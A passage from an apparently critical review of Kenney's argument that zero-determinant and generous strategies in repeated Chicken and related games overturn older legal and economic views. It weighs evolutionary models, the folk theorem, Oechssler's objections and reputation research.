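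In Chicken, the extortioners described above do badly against each other. Each forces its own average payoff to be twice the other's, which is possible only if both average 0, less than the 2/3 they would get by guessing. A driver who always yields gets 4/3 against an extortioner, so yielding would spread in a population of extortioners.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution but can help cooperation to emerge. Extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, because extortioners then never play each other. Many legal relationships also pair members of separate populations, such as employers and workers or landlords and tenants, so the conclusion about extortion is less reassuring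 for law than for a single population.

Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that extortion is only a temporary stage in large populations but more important in small ones. In a population of two, for example, a player who beats the other is also the most successful member.

Stewart and Plotkin later found that generous strategies can take over in large populations, but that this success can undermine itself. In their 2014 model, the payoffs evolved along with the strategies. Cooperators put more and more into their joint effort, which also increased the gain from letting others do the work, and cooperation collapsed. Kenney reports this result in detail and cites further models in which longer memories, more varied behaviour or larger groups protect cooperation. The claim that generosity wins "in the right environment" is therefore defensible,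 but the right environments still have to be identified.

### Evidence from Snowdrift

The tournament and most of the evolutionary results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Kenney offers less evidence for Snowdrift. Kenney quotes Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, who say that more cooperative strategies can replace a large Snowdrift population whose members average a payoff of less than S with one another. S is 2 here, while people who played the one-shot mixed equilibrium would average 8/3. The result describes how a population can leave a very bad state, but it does not establish that everyone will end up shovelling.

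Kenney also says that generous and extortionate strategies "dominate" a Snowdrift game with eight players. Kenney supports this with a diagram from a 2020 paper by Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, but the diagram shows the conditions under which such strategies exist, which doesn't establish that players have a reason to adopt them. A third study placed the players on a grid, where those using a zero-determinant strategy formed thin, unsuccessful clusters in some runs and large, resistant ones in others. As with other grid models, these results probably depend on how agents copy each other.

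### Older explanations of mutual yielding

One-shot Chicken has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. Mutual yielding is not one of them, and no result about repeated play can change that. Kenney says that the Chicago School sees no stable equilibrium in Chicken, or sees one only where one driver swerves and the other does not. But McAdams, a professor at the University of Chicago, emphasised that such games have several equilibria.

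In repeated Chicken, by contrast, game theorists could explain mutual yielding long before 2012. Suppose each round counts δ times as much as the one before, perhaps because δ is the chance that the drivers will meet again. They agree that both will yield, and that anyone who breaks the agreement must yield alone from then on. Keeping the agreement is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 4 now and 0 in every later round. The agreement therefore holds when 2/(1 − δ) is at least 4, that is, when δ is at least 1/2.

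The threat is credible because the driver who carries it out gets 4 per round, and the other cannot do better than yield. The same calculation also gives a threshold of 1/2 for Snowdrift. If the Chicken drivers threatened to go back to guessing, which earns 2/3, δ would have to be at least 0.6.

These are applications of the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes that are not equilibria of the one-shot game. Kenney discusses the theorem in connection with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Chicago scholars, as Kenney acknowledges, accept that repetition makes cooperation in Chicken more likely. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have been proved wrong.

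Drivers who take turns do just as well, averaging 2 each. Turn-taking also doesn't depend on threats about future rounds. The driver whose turn it is to yield gets 0 by yielding and −1 by holding out, so even drivers who care only about the current round have a reason to follow the pattern.

Kenney mentions an article on turn-taking by Sau-Him Paul Lau and Vai-Lam Mui, but says their solution falls short of the cooperation that zero-determinant strategies achieve. This is true for some payoffs. With Roemheld's values of 7, 6, 2 and 0, turn-taking averages 4.5 and mutual yielding earns 6. But if T were 5 instead of 4 in the standard game, turn-taking would average 2.5, while the "pure cooperation" of mutual yielding would still earn each driver only 2.

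Zero-determinant strategies provide another way to sustain mutual yielding. Press and Dyson suggested that two players could agree to fix each other's average payoff at the highest cooperative value, which here is 2. Neither player could then raise or lower their own average by breaking the agreement. If A used one such strategy and B began to hold out every time, B would still average 2 while A's average fell to −0.4.

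Two drivers who use the generous strategy described earlier have a better reason to continue. With these payoffs, neither can average more than 2, and one who always held out would get only 2/3. Kenney is therefore right that mutual yielding can be an equilibrium when Chicken is repeated, but only the strategy that supports it is new.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Forgiveness matters once people make mistakes. Suppose two drivers play Tit for Tat and one holds out by accident. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns holding out and yielding. This lowers their average payoff from 2 to 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, but in Chicken they still average 2.

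A second mistake can do much more harm, because both drivers may hold out and keep crashing until one makes another mistake. The generous driver would yield a quarter of the time after a crash, which soon ends the deadlock. Kenney cites a 2002 study by Bengt Carlsson and K. Ingemar Jönsson in which forgiving strategies became more successful in repeated Chicken as mistakes became more common, while vengeful ones did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This supports Kenney's case for forgiveness in Chicken but weakens the claim that the same answer suits every game.

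### Oechssler's objection

In a footnote, Kenney records objections from Jörg Oechssler, the economist who supervised Roemheld's thesis. Oechssler agreed that zero-determinant strategies apply to all two-by-two games but, according to Kenney, denied that "always swerve" is an equilibrium of Chicken, called the strategies "pretty mechanical" and implied that they do not solve social dilemmas. Kenney replies that Roemheld's diagram clearly shows a cooperative equilibrium, and that two players who understand the strategies can choose it because it benefits them both. Kenney adds that the research should be judged on its own merits, since experts might dismiss an important new idea.

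Oechssler is right about "always swerve". The best reply to a driver who always swerves is to hold out, which earns 4 instead of 2. For both drivers to keep swerving in equilibrium, each must swerve only as long as the other does, or follow some other conditional rule. However, Kenney attributes a different reason to Oechssler, that always swerving is inefficient. This is not true with the standard payoffs, because no outcome gives the two drivers a higher total than when both swerve.

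In the reply, Kenney also mistakes the green point in the diagram for an equilibrium. It marks the highest reference point from which an extortioner can measure gains. Roemheld marks the one-shot equilibria with asterisks and writes that zero-determinant strategies generally do not lead to Nash equilibria, except when each player fixes the other's score.

The strategies are mechanical, since anyone who can follow four probabilities can use one. Players need more insight to agree on a generous strategy, which is closer to what Kenney has in mind. Kenney's answer on social dilemmas is reasonable, because generous strategies sustain cooperation in some of the models.

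### Choosing a convention and designing a court

Repetition makes it harder to predict which convention people will adopt, because it adds equilibria without removing any. Two drivers who meet every day might both yield every time, take turns, or let whoever arrives first go. One driver might also always yield, getting 0 while the other gets 4. All of these are equilibria if the drivers are patient. The four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy depend only on what happened in the last round, so they cannot explain why people would care who arrived first or who owns the land.

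These strategies also require the same two players to keep meeting. Picker's motorist and pedestrian will probably never meet again, so results about endlessly repeated games don't change the argument for liability. When people keep meeting new partners, they can respond to a partner's past behavior only if others tell them about it.

Kenney therefore turns to research on reputation. In a 2021 model by Arunas Radzvilavicius, Taylor Kessinger and Plotkin, institutions that publish people's reputations can support more cooperation if they tolerate occasional bad behaviour than if they are strict. Kenney also describes models of fisheries in which communities enforce catch limits by ostracising anyone who takes too much. This work is more useful to someone designing a court than the zero-determinant results, but it does not show that institutions can rely on cooperation alone, because ostracism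 is a punishment.

In an article for ProMarket, Kenney suggests that the law should treat property owners as stewards for future generations, and acknowledges that cheating and free riding are still unsolved. Stewardship might change how an owner uses a piece of land, but if two people claimed it, a court would still have to decide which of them should yield.
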